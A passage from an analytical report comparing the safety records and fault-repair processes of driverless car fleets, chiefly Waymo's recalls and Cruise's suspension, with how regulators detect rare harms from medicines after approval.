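No single objection comes close to removing the advantage, but together they would remove most of it. The last row is deliberately harsh because it assumes that people report every injury crash, which is certainly false, and counts some crashes twice, since drunk drivers also drive old cars. For airbag deployments, only the objections about newer cars and impaired drivers apply, and the same discounts would leave a 67 percent reduction. On this evidence, Waymo's cars are very probably safer on these streets than sober people in modern cars, though the margin is less certain than the headline figure.

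Empty trips also add miles. If 40 percent of the miles carried no passengers, the injury rate per mile with a passenger would be 0.67 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.1. That is still 70 percent below the human benchmark per vehicle mile. The safety gain would disappear only if Waymo drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced.

Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures too, so their absence doesn't bias the comparison. But the 82 percent figure doesn't cover driving at 65 mph, and California barred Waymo from freeways because of construction zones, which suggests that a good record on city streets may not carry over. TechSpot reports that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark, but that may be because a taxi fleet does more of its driving at night.

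Crash statistics leave out some harms. Waymo's data include crashes in which a car hits a stopped robotaxi, but not the death of a patient whose ambulance gets stuck behind one. Such delays would have to have killed or seriously harmed dozens of people over the same miles to offset the 55 serious crashes that Waymo seems to have avoided. That seems unlikely, but finding out would require fire departments and ambulance services to record how long robotaxis delay them and what happens to the patients.

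### Other fleets

Waymo's record is not evidence about the whole industry. American companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), only Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage.

| Fleet | Crashes | Driverless miles | What an outsider can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Federal reports, sorted by outcome | 271.3 million to June 2026 | Rates by city and crash type |
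| Zoox | 10 police-reportable, 2021 to 2024 | Not volunteered | A count, but no rate |
| Tesla's robotaxis | Federal reports | Not volunteered | A count, but no rate |
| Cruise (closed) | 50 police-reportable, 2021 to 2024 | Reported to California for part of its service | A rough rate for San Francisco |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | Outside the US system | More than 118 million announced by early 2026 | No rate comparable with the American ones |

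Zoox's ten crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how many miles its cars drove. Over 5 million miles, the rate would be 2 per million, half the human rate in the IIHS study, but over 1 million miles it would be 10 per million, two and a half times the human rate. Tesla's robotaxi service opened in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied, so even counting its police-reportable crashes would require a new analysis. That analysis would also have to separate rides with a company employee on board from rides without one, since an employee who can intervene may prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

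Driverless cars are hard to identify in the federal files because companies fill in the driver field differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the driver of its driverless cars, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who searched the 2021 to 2024 reports for "None" would find 455 incidents involving Waymo and one involving any other company, and might wrongly conclude that other companies' driverless cars had hardly ever crashed.

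Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was about half as large or smaller. Waymo accounts for 79 percent of the incidents, so the result mostly describes Waymo. The mix also doesn't measure how often cars crash, since a fleet that crashed ten times as often as Waymo in every category would have the same mix.

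The one direct comparison between companies suggests that their crash rates can differ a lot. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that companies reported to California regulators and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. Cruise had driven less than a million driverless miles there, so the estimate is rough. Still, both companies ran level 4 cars in the same city, and a regulator who judged Cruise by Waymo's record would have been too optimistic.

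Apollo Go's 118 million miles would be enough for a good estimate of its injury rate if there were also a count of injury crashes over those miles, under a stated definition. Comparing that rate with that of human drivers would also require a benchmark from the same Chinese cities. The American reports provide none of this data for Apollo Go or its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide. Waymo's percentages can't substitute for it because they depend on how Americans drive as well as on how Waymo does.

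## Finding and repairing a fault that every car shares

A low crash rate does not show whether a company can repair a known fault. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that vehicles have a safety defect, together with a plan to fix it. Driverless cars usually stay in service and receive new software. On the recall form, the company estimates what share of the recalled vehicles has the defect. Waymo put it at 100 percent for 672 vehicles in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) and again for 1,212 vehicles in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The November 2026 recall covered almost seven times as many cars as the June 2024 recall, so a shared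 fault now has many more chances to be triggered.

A repair has six steps: detect the fault, restrict where or when the cars drive, find the cause, update the fleet, check that the update works, and watch for the fault to return. The table shows these steps for three faults, with most dates taken from Waymo's filings.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in the filing | September 22, 2025 | April 20, 2026 | April 11, 2026 |
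| Restriction | None during school-bus hours in Austin | Same day | Late April, and again on May 19 |
| Software update | November 5 to 17, 2025 | Fixed by October, according to Waymo | June 16 to 29, 2026 |
| Recall filed | December 10, 2025 | May 6, 2026 | June 17, 2026 |
| Later events | Violations from late 2025 into 2026 | Cars entered flooded streets in May | 11 entries from October 1 to November 9 |

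### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and moved it on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behavior before the release, so engineers who tested only the new prediction method could easily have missed the fault.

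Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. People outside the company revealed other cases. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video, and the Austin school district documented 19 violations. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of these violations, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October, it considered earlier cases likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

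The update itself was quick. On October 30 a Waymo safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and by November 17, eight weeks after the first known event, all 3,067 affected cars had the new software. Waymo filed the recall afterward, in December.

But Waymo did not restrict its service while it worked on the fault. On November 20 the Austin school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Waymo refused (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). One argument for refusing is that many passengers would have switched to human drivers, who have more crashes and also pass school buses illegally. That argument depends on the update having worked, and by December 1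 the district had counted a 20th citation. The NTSB is investigating two more cases in Austin, on January 12 and 14, 2026.

School Bus Fleet reports the district's complaint that five violations occurred after Waymo's reassuring letter of November 5. Those violations are weaker evidence against the update because some cars did not receive it until November 17.

Waymo may also have found only part of the cause. It linked 12 citations to the fault, while schools in Austin and Atlanta had documented a total of 25 violations. The same fault may have caused some of the other violations without leading to citations. But if a separate fault caused some of them, this update could not have fixed it.

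On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the remedy had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

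This is encouraging, though a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for the summer during that period. Waymo's safety chief has said that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). If 3,000 of these each week involve a stopped bus, twenty school weeks without a citation would cover 60,000 encounters, and by the rule of three, the rate of cited violations would probably be below 1 in 20,000. If only one violation in ten leads to a citation, the cars could still be passing a stopped bus once or twice a week. NHTSA could estimate the rate more precisely by asking Waymo for its recordings of the encounters.

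### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 times that the company's cars drove into freeway construction zones. In six cases, in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past signs closing a ramp. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, they drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to Waymo, the software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Improving recognition alone would not fix the second problem.

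After the Phoenix entries, Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its service responded to freeway closures. The Bay Area entries followed within a month. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on a recall on June 8. It began updating the cars on June 16 and started returning them to freeways on June 25, slightly earlier than the July date in press reports. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

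The cars nevertheless entered closed lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarizes the November filing, which lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

An error that looks extremely rare per mile may be fairly common in the situation that triggers it. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 23 million miles in those 40 days, or about 2 million miles for each entry into a closed freeway lane. But the cars could make this error only on freeways. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways, which is a guess, there was one entry per about 210,000 freeway miles. If the cars also met a closed lane once every 1,000 freeway miles, they drove into about 1 in 210 of them.

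The counts show little sign that the June update helped, with 13 entries over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. The comparison is rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and had a larger fleet by autumn. Several cars also drove into the same zone, so the entries were not independent.

On November 6 a Waymo also tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars with flashing lights create a traffic break by weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Crews can then clear debris from the road ahead, so a car that gets past could reach people who think the road is empty.

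These incidents led to the California DMV's freeway ban of November 11 and Waymo's nationwide halt to freeway rides. Waymo filed the recall of 4,488 vehicles on November 19. It was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Until the remedy is ready, staying off freeways is the only protection.

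### Restrictions while engineers work

A restriction can protect people before anyone understands a fault. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the water washed a Waymo off a road in San Antonio. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

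This was the fastest response to any of the three faults, but the restriction depended on predicting where water would collect. It did not prevent the May pause in Georgia and Texas that CBS News reported. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it told Waymo to file an amended report because the final remedy was missing. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

Waymo took much longer to fix the fault behind its other November recall. On May 8, 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand signaled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and it moved into the intersection and collided with another vehicle. The failure resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on November 6, six months after the crash.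 In the meantime, Waymo could have routed its cars around intersections where it knew police were directing traffic, although officers often have to take over without warning.

### Checking that an update works

Engineers can first replay the recorded failures in simulation with the new software. Even if the car now avoids all 13 spring entries, the software may have learned only the particular signs and cones in those recordings. Engineers therefore also have to vary the lighting, the spacing of the cones and the surrounding traffic.

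Engineers also have to check that the update has not created a different danger. The school-bus fault and some of the closed-lane entries came from wrong priorities, which Waymo then changed. The feature that made cars move out of a school bus's way presumably also helped other priority vehicles get through. After the update, a car might wait correctly for a school bus but block an ambulance behind it. Engineers look for such side effects with regression tests, which repeat old scenarios on new software.

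Checking an update through ordinary service takes a long time. If the old software caused one entry per 2 million miles, a tenfold improvement would mean one per 20 million. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive 60 million miles, or 15 weeks, without an entry to demonstrate that improvement.

Even that could be misleading. AutoSpies lists no entries between the return to freeways on June 25 and October 1. If there really were none, the fleet drove about 56 million miles without one and then had 11 in less than six weeks. Waymo expanded its California service area in August, and the mix of roadworks may have changed too. A long period without failures is good evidence only while the roads and the software stay roughly the same.

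Testing the trigger directly would be much faster. Waymo says it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. If 30 such cars each approached five closed lanes a night, they would encounter 3,000 closures in 20 nights. Any closure at which the specialist had to take over would count as a failure. If there were no failures, the software's error rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. The DMV could ask for such a result before it lifts the freeway ban, from tests that include closures in cities where the engineers had not developed the update.

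Federal follow-up is poorly suited to software. For the recall of May 2025, NHTSA required eight quarterly status reports, which mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That number matters when owners have to bring their cars to a garage, but Waymo owns its fleet and can update 100 percent of it within days, whether or not the remedy works. The school-bus query is a better check because it examines what the cars did after the update, but NHTSA opened it almost a year later.

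### A power cut in San Francisco

An event outside the fleet can also make many cars fail together. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as an intersection where everyone stops and takes turns, but many of them stopped and did not move on. This account comes from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

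When its software is uncertain, a car requests help from a remote agent, but too many cars were sending requests at once. Cars stood still for at least two minutes almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 cars manually. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters by several minutes on their way to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone.

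A support office that normally copes can suddenly fail when many cars need help at the same time. In a simplified example, suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once every ten hours. The office gets 100 requests an hour, and 20 agents who spend three minutes on each can handle 400. If all 1,000 cars need help at once, the last one waits two and a half hours. With 40 agents, it would still wait an hour and a quarter.

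Better handling of dark traffic lights would prevent a repeat of this failure. But a phone outage or an earthquake could also make hundreds of cars request help at once, so Waymo also needs cars that can get out of the way without help, and emergency crews need a way to move them. San Francisco now uses geofences, virtual boundaries that the cars may not cross, to keep them away from large events.

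### Cruise and incomplete disclosure

The repair cycle also depends on the company telling regulators what happened. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi's software registered a collision with a woman but misclassified it as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, which would have been sensible after a minor crash, and dragged her underneath it. Other Cruise cars had the same software, and in November the company recalled 950 of them to change how they responded to a collision.

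By then Cruise had lost the regulators' trust. On October 24 California's DMV suspended its driverless permits. Cruise lost its permits both to test and to carry the public without a driver, according to a California State Assembly review of the state's permits. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown the whole video, but a law firm hired by Cruise later found that its staff had not pointed out the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

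The software fault was probably repairable. But regulators usually depend on the company for both the recordings that reveal a fault and the evidence that an update fixed it. If the company leaves out the worst part of a crash, regulators can't rely on its account of the repair. Waymo's filings at least list repeated failures in enough detail for outsiders to compare the periods before and after an update.

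### Fast updates and repeated errors

Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology. There is a good argument for this view. When a human driver gets a ticket for passing a school bus, at most that one driver learns from it. Waymo changed the behavior of 3,067 cars within eight weeks, and no government could retrain that many people so quickly. A successful fix also applies to every car that joins the fleet later, unless another update undoes it.

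But an update also introduced the school-bus fault. Thousands of human drivers would not all start misjudging school buses in the same month. Identical software can also repeat a mistake before anyone can intervene. In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while it was being towed backward at an angle. Waymo recalled the software after discussing the collisions with NHTSA (Waymo, 2024). Humans sometimes copy each other's mistakes too. When a Waymo pulled into a coned-off area near a San Francisco freeway ramp in April 2024, five other Waymos and several human drivers followed it in, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

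The record of 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that Waymo can distribute updates quickly, but gives much less support to the claim that it repairs faults quickly. The school-bus update took eight weeks, but citations continued until about March 2026, roughly six months after the first known event. The closed-lane fault still had no final remedy seven months after the first Phoenix entry. In both cases Waymo relied on an update that later proved inadequate.

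These are only a few faults, and we know about them because they caused trouble. Waymo has probably fixed many others that never became public, so its overall success rate at fixing faults may be much better. Still, a company should keep a restriction in place until it has shown that its update works, at least where a failure could kill someone.

### A strong average with an unacceptable fault

When CBS News asked about the school-bus investigation, Waymo pointed to its fivefold reduction in injury crashes. In its report on the freeway ban, the Los Angeles Times found in federal data that the fleet's crash rate per million miles was falling. A fleet with a dangerous fault can still have a low and falling crash rate, because the fault affects only a tiny share of the miles.

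The cars entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days, or about 100 times a year. If 1 entry in 200 killed a road worker, the fault would cause one death every two years. Human drivers would cause about 2.5 deaths over the 208 million miles the fleet drives in a year, at a rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles. If the cars caused no other deaths, the fleet would still cause 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, but every person it killed would be a road worker in a zone closed to traffic.

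At 1 death in 50 entries, the fault would kill two people a year and cancel most of the fleet's advantage. Eleven entries without a collision cannot rule out that rate, because 11 entries would pass without a death 80 percent of the time. The 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a collision is about 24 percent per entry.

A single crash can also point to a shared fault. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours, and Waymo reported minor injuries. The company argues that its car greatly reduced the speed of the impact. NHTSA is investigating whether the car had been driving cautiously enough beforehand, given the school and the children nearby. If the software drives too fast past schools, every Waymo has that fault, and the fleet's low overall rate of pedestrian injuries could hide it for a long time.

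The closed-lane fault is unacceptable despite the good average because it puts an identifiable group at risk, which Koopman's conditions forbid, and because Waymo can avoid the danger while it works on a repair. Taking the cars off freeways pushes some passengers into human-driven cars, but Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so outsiders cannot tell whether those passengers are any less safe. The DMV was right to ban the cars from freeways and leave the rest of the service running. Grounding the whole fleet would have been a mistake on this evidence, since it would also have removed the cars from the city streets where their record is strong.

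## Detecting rare harm after a medicine goes on sale

A driverless car's cameras record its mistake when it enters a closed lane, but when a medicine damages a patient's liver, the only trace may be an abnormal blood test, which the doctor may blame on a virus or alcohol. Drug companies and regulators have to work out from incomplete reports whether the medicine caused the harm before they can decide what to do about it.

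### Why some harm appears late

Even trials with nearly 3,000 people, like zasocitinib's, would probably miss liver failure that affects 1 patient in 20,000. If a million people took the medicine, about 50 would develop it. Trials also miss harm that appears only after they end, and harm to the kinds of patient they exclude.

A medicine can also become dangerous when taken with another drug. Terfenadine, a hay-fever pill, went on sale in the United States in 1985. A liver enzyme normally converts almost all of it into another substance before it reaches the rest of the body. Some antibiotics and antifungal drugs block that enzyme, so terfenadine builds up and blocks hERG, the heart channel that developers now routinely check new drugs against. Some patients who took such a combination died of a disturbed heartbeat. A trial that excluded people taking the other drugs could not have revealed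 this danger.

### Counting reports

The oldest way to find such harms is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the regulator about a suspected side effect. According to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, about two thirds of the FDA's major drug-safety actions in 2009 relied on these reports. The FDA said in March 2026 that it had been processing about 6 million reports a year, on products from drugs to cosmetics, in seven separate databases. It is now merging the databases into one system that publishes reports immediately instead of quarterly.

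Nobody can read millions of reports closely, so analysts look for drugs where an unusually large share of the reports concern one kind of harm. This is called disproportionality analysis, and its simplest version is the proportional reporting ratio.

| | Reports of liver injury | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% |

ratio = 2% ÷ 0.2% = 10

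Liver injury takes up ten times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. To allow for chance, analysts calculate a 95 percent range:

10 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/20 − 1/1,000 + 1/200 − 1/100,000)) ≈ 6.3 to 15.8

The whole range is well above 1, so the result is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It does not mean that the drug makes liver injury ten times as likely, because the ratio would be 10 whether the 20 reports came from 10,000 users or 10 million. No one knows how many injuries went unreported, or how many of the 20 patients had hepatitis.

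The ratio can also change even if the drug's effects stay the same. If a television program about the drug prompts 40 more people to report liver injuries, the ratio rises to almost 29. If one older drug with a notorious liver problem adds 1,800 liver reports to the comparison group, the ratio falls to about 1 and the signal disappears. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) mentions both publicity and this second problem, called masking. It recommends considering separate analyses by age group or region, which worked better than one overall ratio in large international databases.

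Analysts also have to decide how strong a signal must be before someone follows it up. The guideline warns that requiring the lower end of the range to be well above 1 could miss a drug that raises a risk only moderately, so it favors limiting false alarms by requiring more reports. For example, if a drug had only 50 reports and one mentioned liver injury, the ratio would again be 10 and the lower end of its range would be 1.4, so a single report would count as a signal.

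Statistical screening could have detected about 54 percent of important safety issues earlier than routine methods did, according to a study described in PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*. But researchers often publish reports of suspected side effects that nobody follows up. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for later research on 56 suspected side effects of 24 drugs and found no confirmatory study for any of them. Some of those suspicions may be correct, but patients and doctors cannot tell which.

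### Rofecoxib and ordinary heart attacks

Spontaneous reports work best for illnesses that are rare without the drug, but rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused a common illness. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2, an enzyme involved in pain and inflammation, and was meant to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers.

The first strong warning came in 2000, from a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients. Heart attacks affected about 0.4 percent of those on rofecoxib and 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so researchers could not tell whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks, naproxen prevented them, or the difference was due to chance. Some early evidence supported a mechanism for harm, because drugs of rofecoxib's type reduce prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent blood clots.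 The FDA added the heart findings to the label in 2002, and the drug stayed on sale.

The answer came from a trial that compared rofecoxib with a placebo to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported the findings in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*. According to NEJM Clinician, 3.6 percent of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event over three years, compared with 2.0 percent on placebo. That was 46 people against 26, in a trial of 2,586. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004, more than five years after its approval.

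The original report said the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. The journal retracted that statement in 2006 because of an error in the statistical analysis, so the harm may have begun earlier.

At the trial's rates, a million people taking rofecoxib for three years would have about 16,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That is over 300 times the rate of liver failure in the earlier example, but the harm was much harder to notice. A doctor with 50 such patients would expect one event over three years without the drug and 1.8 with it. When a 65-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller, let alone report it.

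Finding this harm depended more on a placebo group and several years of follow-up than on a huge number of patients. Takeda's long-term study of zasocitinib lasts several years but has no comparison group. The general population is a poor substitute because people with psoriasis tend to have more heart disease than average.

### Health records and required studies

The rofecoxib case led to demands for better monitoring. According to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*, a 2007 law required the FDA to build a national system for finding drug risks in health-care data, and the agency launched its Sentinel program the next year.

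Insurance and hospital records include the number of people who took a drug, which spontaneous reports lack. Suppose 30 of 100,000 new users of a drug suffer a liver injury within a year, compared with 10 of 100,000 similar patients on an older drug. The risk is three times as high, but that amounts to 1 extra injury per 5,000 patients, which a doctor can weigh against the benefit. Making sure the two groups are similar is the hard part. If doctors give the new drug mostly to people for whom the old one failed, those people may have been sicker from the start.

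So far, researchers have used such records more to test suspicions than to find new ones. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* cites a review of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals, only 2.9 percent of which rested on this kind of data, and most of those had first come from somewhere else. Three recent Sentinel studies searched for unknown side effects, including those of the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide, and none of their alerts led to a new signal. A computer that compares one drug with thousands of diagnoses will find many coincidences. In a pilot study with British doctors' records, reviewers dismissed more than 400 of around 500 statistical signals at the first check.

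Regulators can also order companies to keep studying a drug. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one such requirement. A study's usefulness depends on its design. South Korea required studies that only recorded what happened to patients on the drug, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* notes that they can't support comparative conclusions. In one study, 40 percent of patients had an adverse event, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many would have had one without the drug. A study like that would probably have missed the danger of rofecoxib.

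### How often approved drugs turn out less safe

Downing, Shah and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. The median follow-up was 11.7 years, according to the abstract, which katheride reproduces in the medical-college library post *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. In that time, 71 of the drugs (32 percent) had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's strongest kind of label warning), 59 safety communications to doctors or the public, and 3 withdrawals. Half of the affected drugs had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval.

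*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, a larger 2026 study by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, reported a lower figure. It found the same kinds of event for 130 of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, or 23 percent. AJMC puts withdrawals at 1.4 percent, about the same as in the earlier study. The lower percentage does not prove that newer drugs are safer, because some had been on sale for only five years.

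Comparing drugs over their first five years is fairer. Within that time, the FDA acted on 20.7 percent of drugs approved before the 2007 law took effect and 14.4 percent of those approved after, a difference that chance could explain. Among the drugs it acted on, the median time to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. That could mean that monitoring improved or that the later drugs' problems were easier to see.

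The percentage also depends heavily on what researchers count. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, included ordinary additions to label warnings and found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 percent. Only six received a new boxed warning, and only two left the market for safety reasons. All 52 drugs had also reached patients early, based on indirect signs of benefit. In Downing's study, drugs with accelerated approval had about 2.2 times as many safety events as other drugs.

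These figures don't measure the share of drugs that regulators should have rejected. Joseph Ross, who worked on all three studies, told The Hospitalist that safety communications show the FDA is following new drugs well. That is partly right, since a regulator that didn't look for harm would find none to report. But patients had been taking many of these drugs for years before they or their doctors learned of the danger.

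### From a warning to withdrawal

A regulator can respond in several ways, and most of them have a rough counterpart for driverless cars.

| Response | Example for a medicine | Closest counterpart for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Label warnings about infections, cancer and blood clots on JAK inhibitors | A notice to riders, which does not change how the car drives |
| Restricted use | Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, only after a negative pregnancy test for women who could become pregnant | A ban from freeways |
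| Required monitoring | Regular white-cell counts for US patients on clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, until 2025 | A specialist behind the wheel |
| Suspension | Ponatinib, a leukemia drug, in 2013 | A pause in service |
| Withdrawal | Rofecoxib in 2004 | Permanent loss of the permit |
| Repair | None for the same molecule | A software update |

The FDA can require restrictions and monitoring as well as a new label. *Use of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (2020) lists training for doctors, certification of those who prescribe or dispense the drug, and patient registries. *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab* describes removal from the market as rare. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* recounts that ponatinib left the market because of life-threatening blood clots and narrowed blood vessels, but returned after only two months because the benefits still outweighed the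 risks for a narrow group of patients.

A limit on who may take a drug resembles a limit on where a car may drive, but it is harder to enforce. A driverless car's software can apply a freeway ban on every trip, while a drug limit depends on doctors following it. Suppose a million people take a drug, 50,000 of them have kidney disease, and the drug seriously injures 1 in 100 of those 50,000, or 500 people. If the regulator tells doctors not to prescribe it to kidney patients and they comply nine times out of ten, 50 people are still injured. After the FDA put a boxed warning on terfenadine in 1992, some doctors kept prescribing it with the drugs named in the warning.

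The limit also works only if doctors can tell who is at risk. They can do this for abacavir, an HIV drug, by testing for a gene variant that makes some patients prone to a dangerous allergic reaction. In a trial of almost 2,000 people, testing before treatment reduced confirmed reactions from 2.7 percent to zero. This comes close to repairing the drug, although the molecule is unchanged. The company that sold terfenadine went further and sold fexofenadine, which the liver makes from terfenadine and which does not disturb the heart in the same way. But fexofenadine was a new drug that needed its own approval, and terfenadine left the US market only in 1998.

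Waymo can send a software fix to its whole fleet within days, though its updates for handling school buses and closed lanes proved inadequate. Withdrawing a medicine takes longer and deprives everyone of its benefit, but there is no doubt that it prevents further harm.

### The missing record of AI-designed medicines

An AI-designed medicine would go through the same monitoring. A reporting ratio depends on the drug and injury named in reports, so it makes no difference whether a chemist or a program proposed the molecule. The FDA could restrict or withdraw the medicine in the same ways.

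Medicines could differ in how much is known about their risks when they go on sale. The FDA approved brepocitinib, a pill for a rare muscle and skin disease, in 2026. According to BioSpace's *Priovant nabs first FDA approval for targeted tablet in dermatomyositis*, it carried a boxed warning from the outset, as expected from the record of other JAK inhibitors. There would be no such record to inform the first label of rentosertib, or of a conventional drug with a new target.

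Several medicines from one design program might also share a harm that the program failed to predict. Suppose ten of them each have 100 reports, two of which mention liver injury. A regulator that requires at least three such reports before investigating a drug would investigate none of them, but together they have 20 liver reports out of 1,000, as in the worked example. Recording which software designed each drug would take little effort and would let analysts pool reports this way. They might find nothing, because drugs from the same program can act on different proteins.

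There is no direct evidence yet on rare harm from AI-designed medicines, because none on AIAIAI.FYI's list has full FDA approval. Even wide use of mprosevir, the Covid-19 drug approved in China, would reveal little about harm from years of treatment. The drug is for adults with mild to moderate infections, according to Global Times, and such patients usually take an antiviral for only a few days.

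Baricitinib's safety record cannot show whether molecules invented by AI have more or fewer hidden dangers, because chemists designed the drug by conventional methods. Doctors were already using it for arthritis, and knew its main side effects, when software from the British company BenevolentAI helped to identify it as a possible treatment for Covid-19 in early 2020. The FDA approved it for some hospital patients with Covid-19 in 2022. Its record can help in judging an old drug in a new group of patients.

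That evidence will take years to collect. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027 and a safety problem appears after the 4.2 years typical of the affected drugs in Downing's study, doctors will learn of it in mid-2031. Even ten AI-designed medicines, each on sale for ten years, would provide little evidence of whether such medicines have more or fewer safety events than usual. At the usual rate, about three would have a safety event, but chance alone could produce anywhere from one to six.

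## Licensing driverless cars and assigning liability

A drug company must persuade a regulator that its medicine is safe and effective before selling it. In most of the United States, a company can put a driverless car on the road without showing any federal agency how well it drives. Governments elsewhere want more evidence in advance, though none requires anything like a phase 3 trial.

| Place | What the company must show before release | After release |
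|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Nothing about driving; it certifies that the car's equipment meets federal standards | It reports crashes, and NHTSA can order a recall |
| California | Test miles and a safety case, to the DMV | It reports miles, crashes and stranded cars; the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit |
| Great Britain (full system planned for 2027) | That the car drives safely and legally, to the national government | The government monitors the cars and can fine the company or withdraw its authorization |
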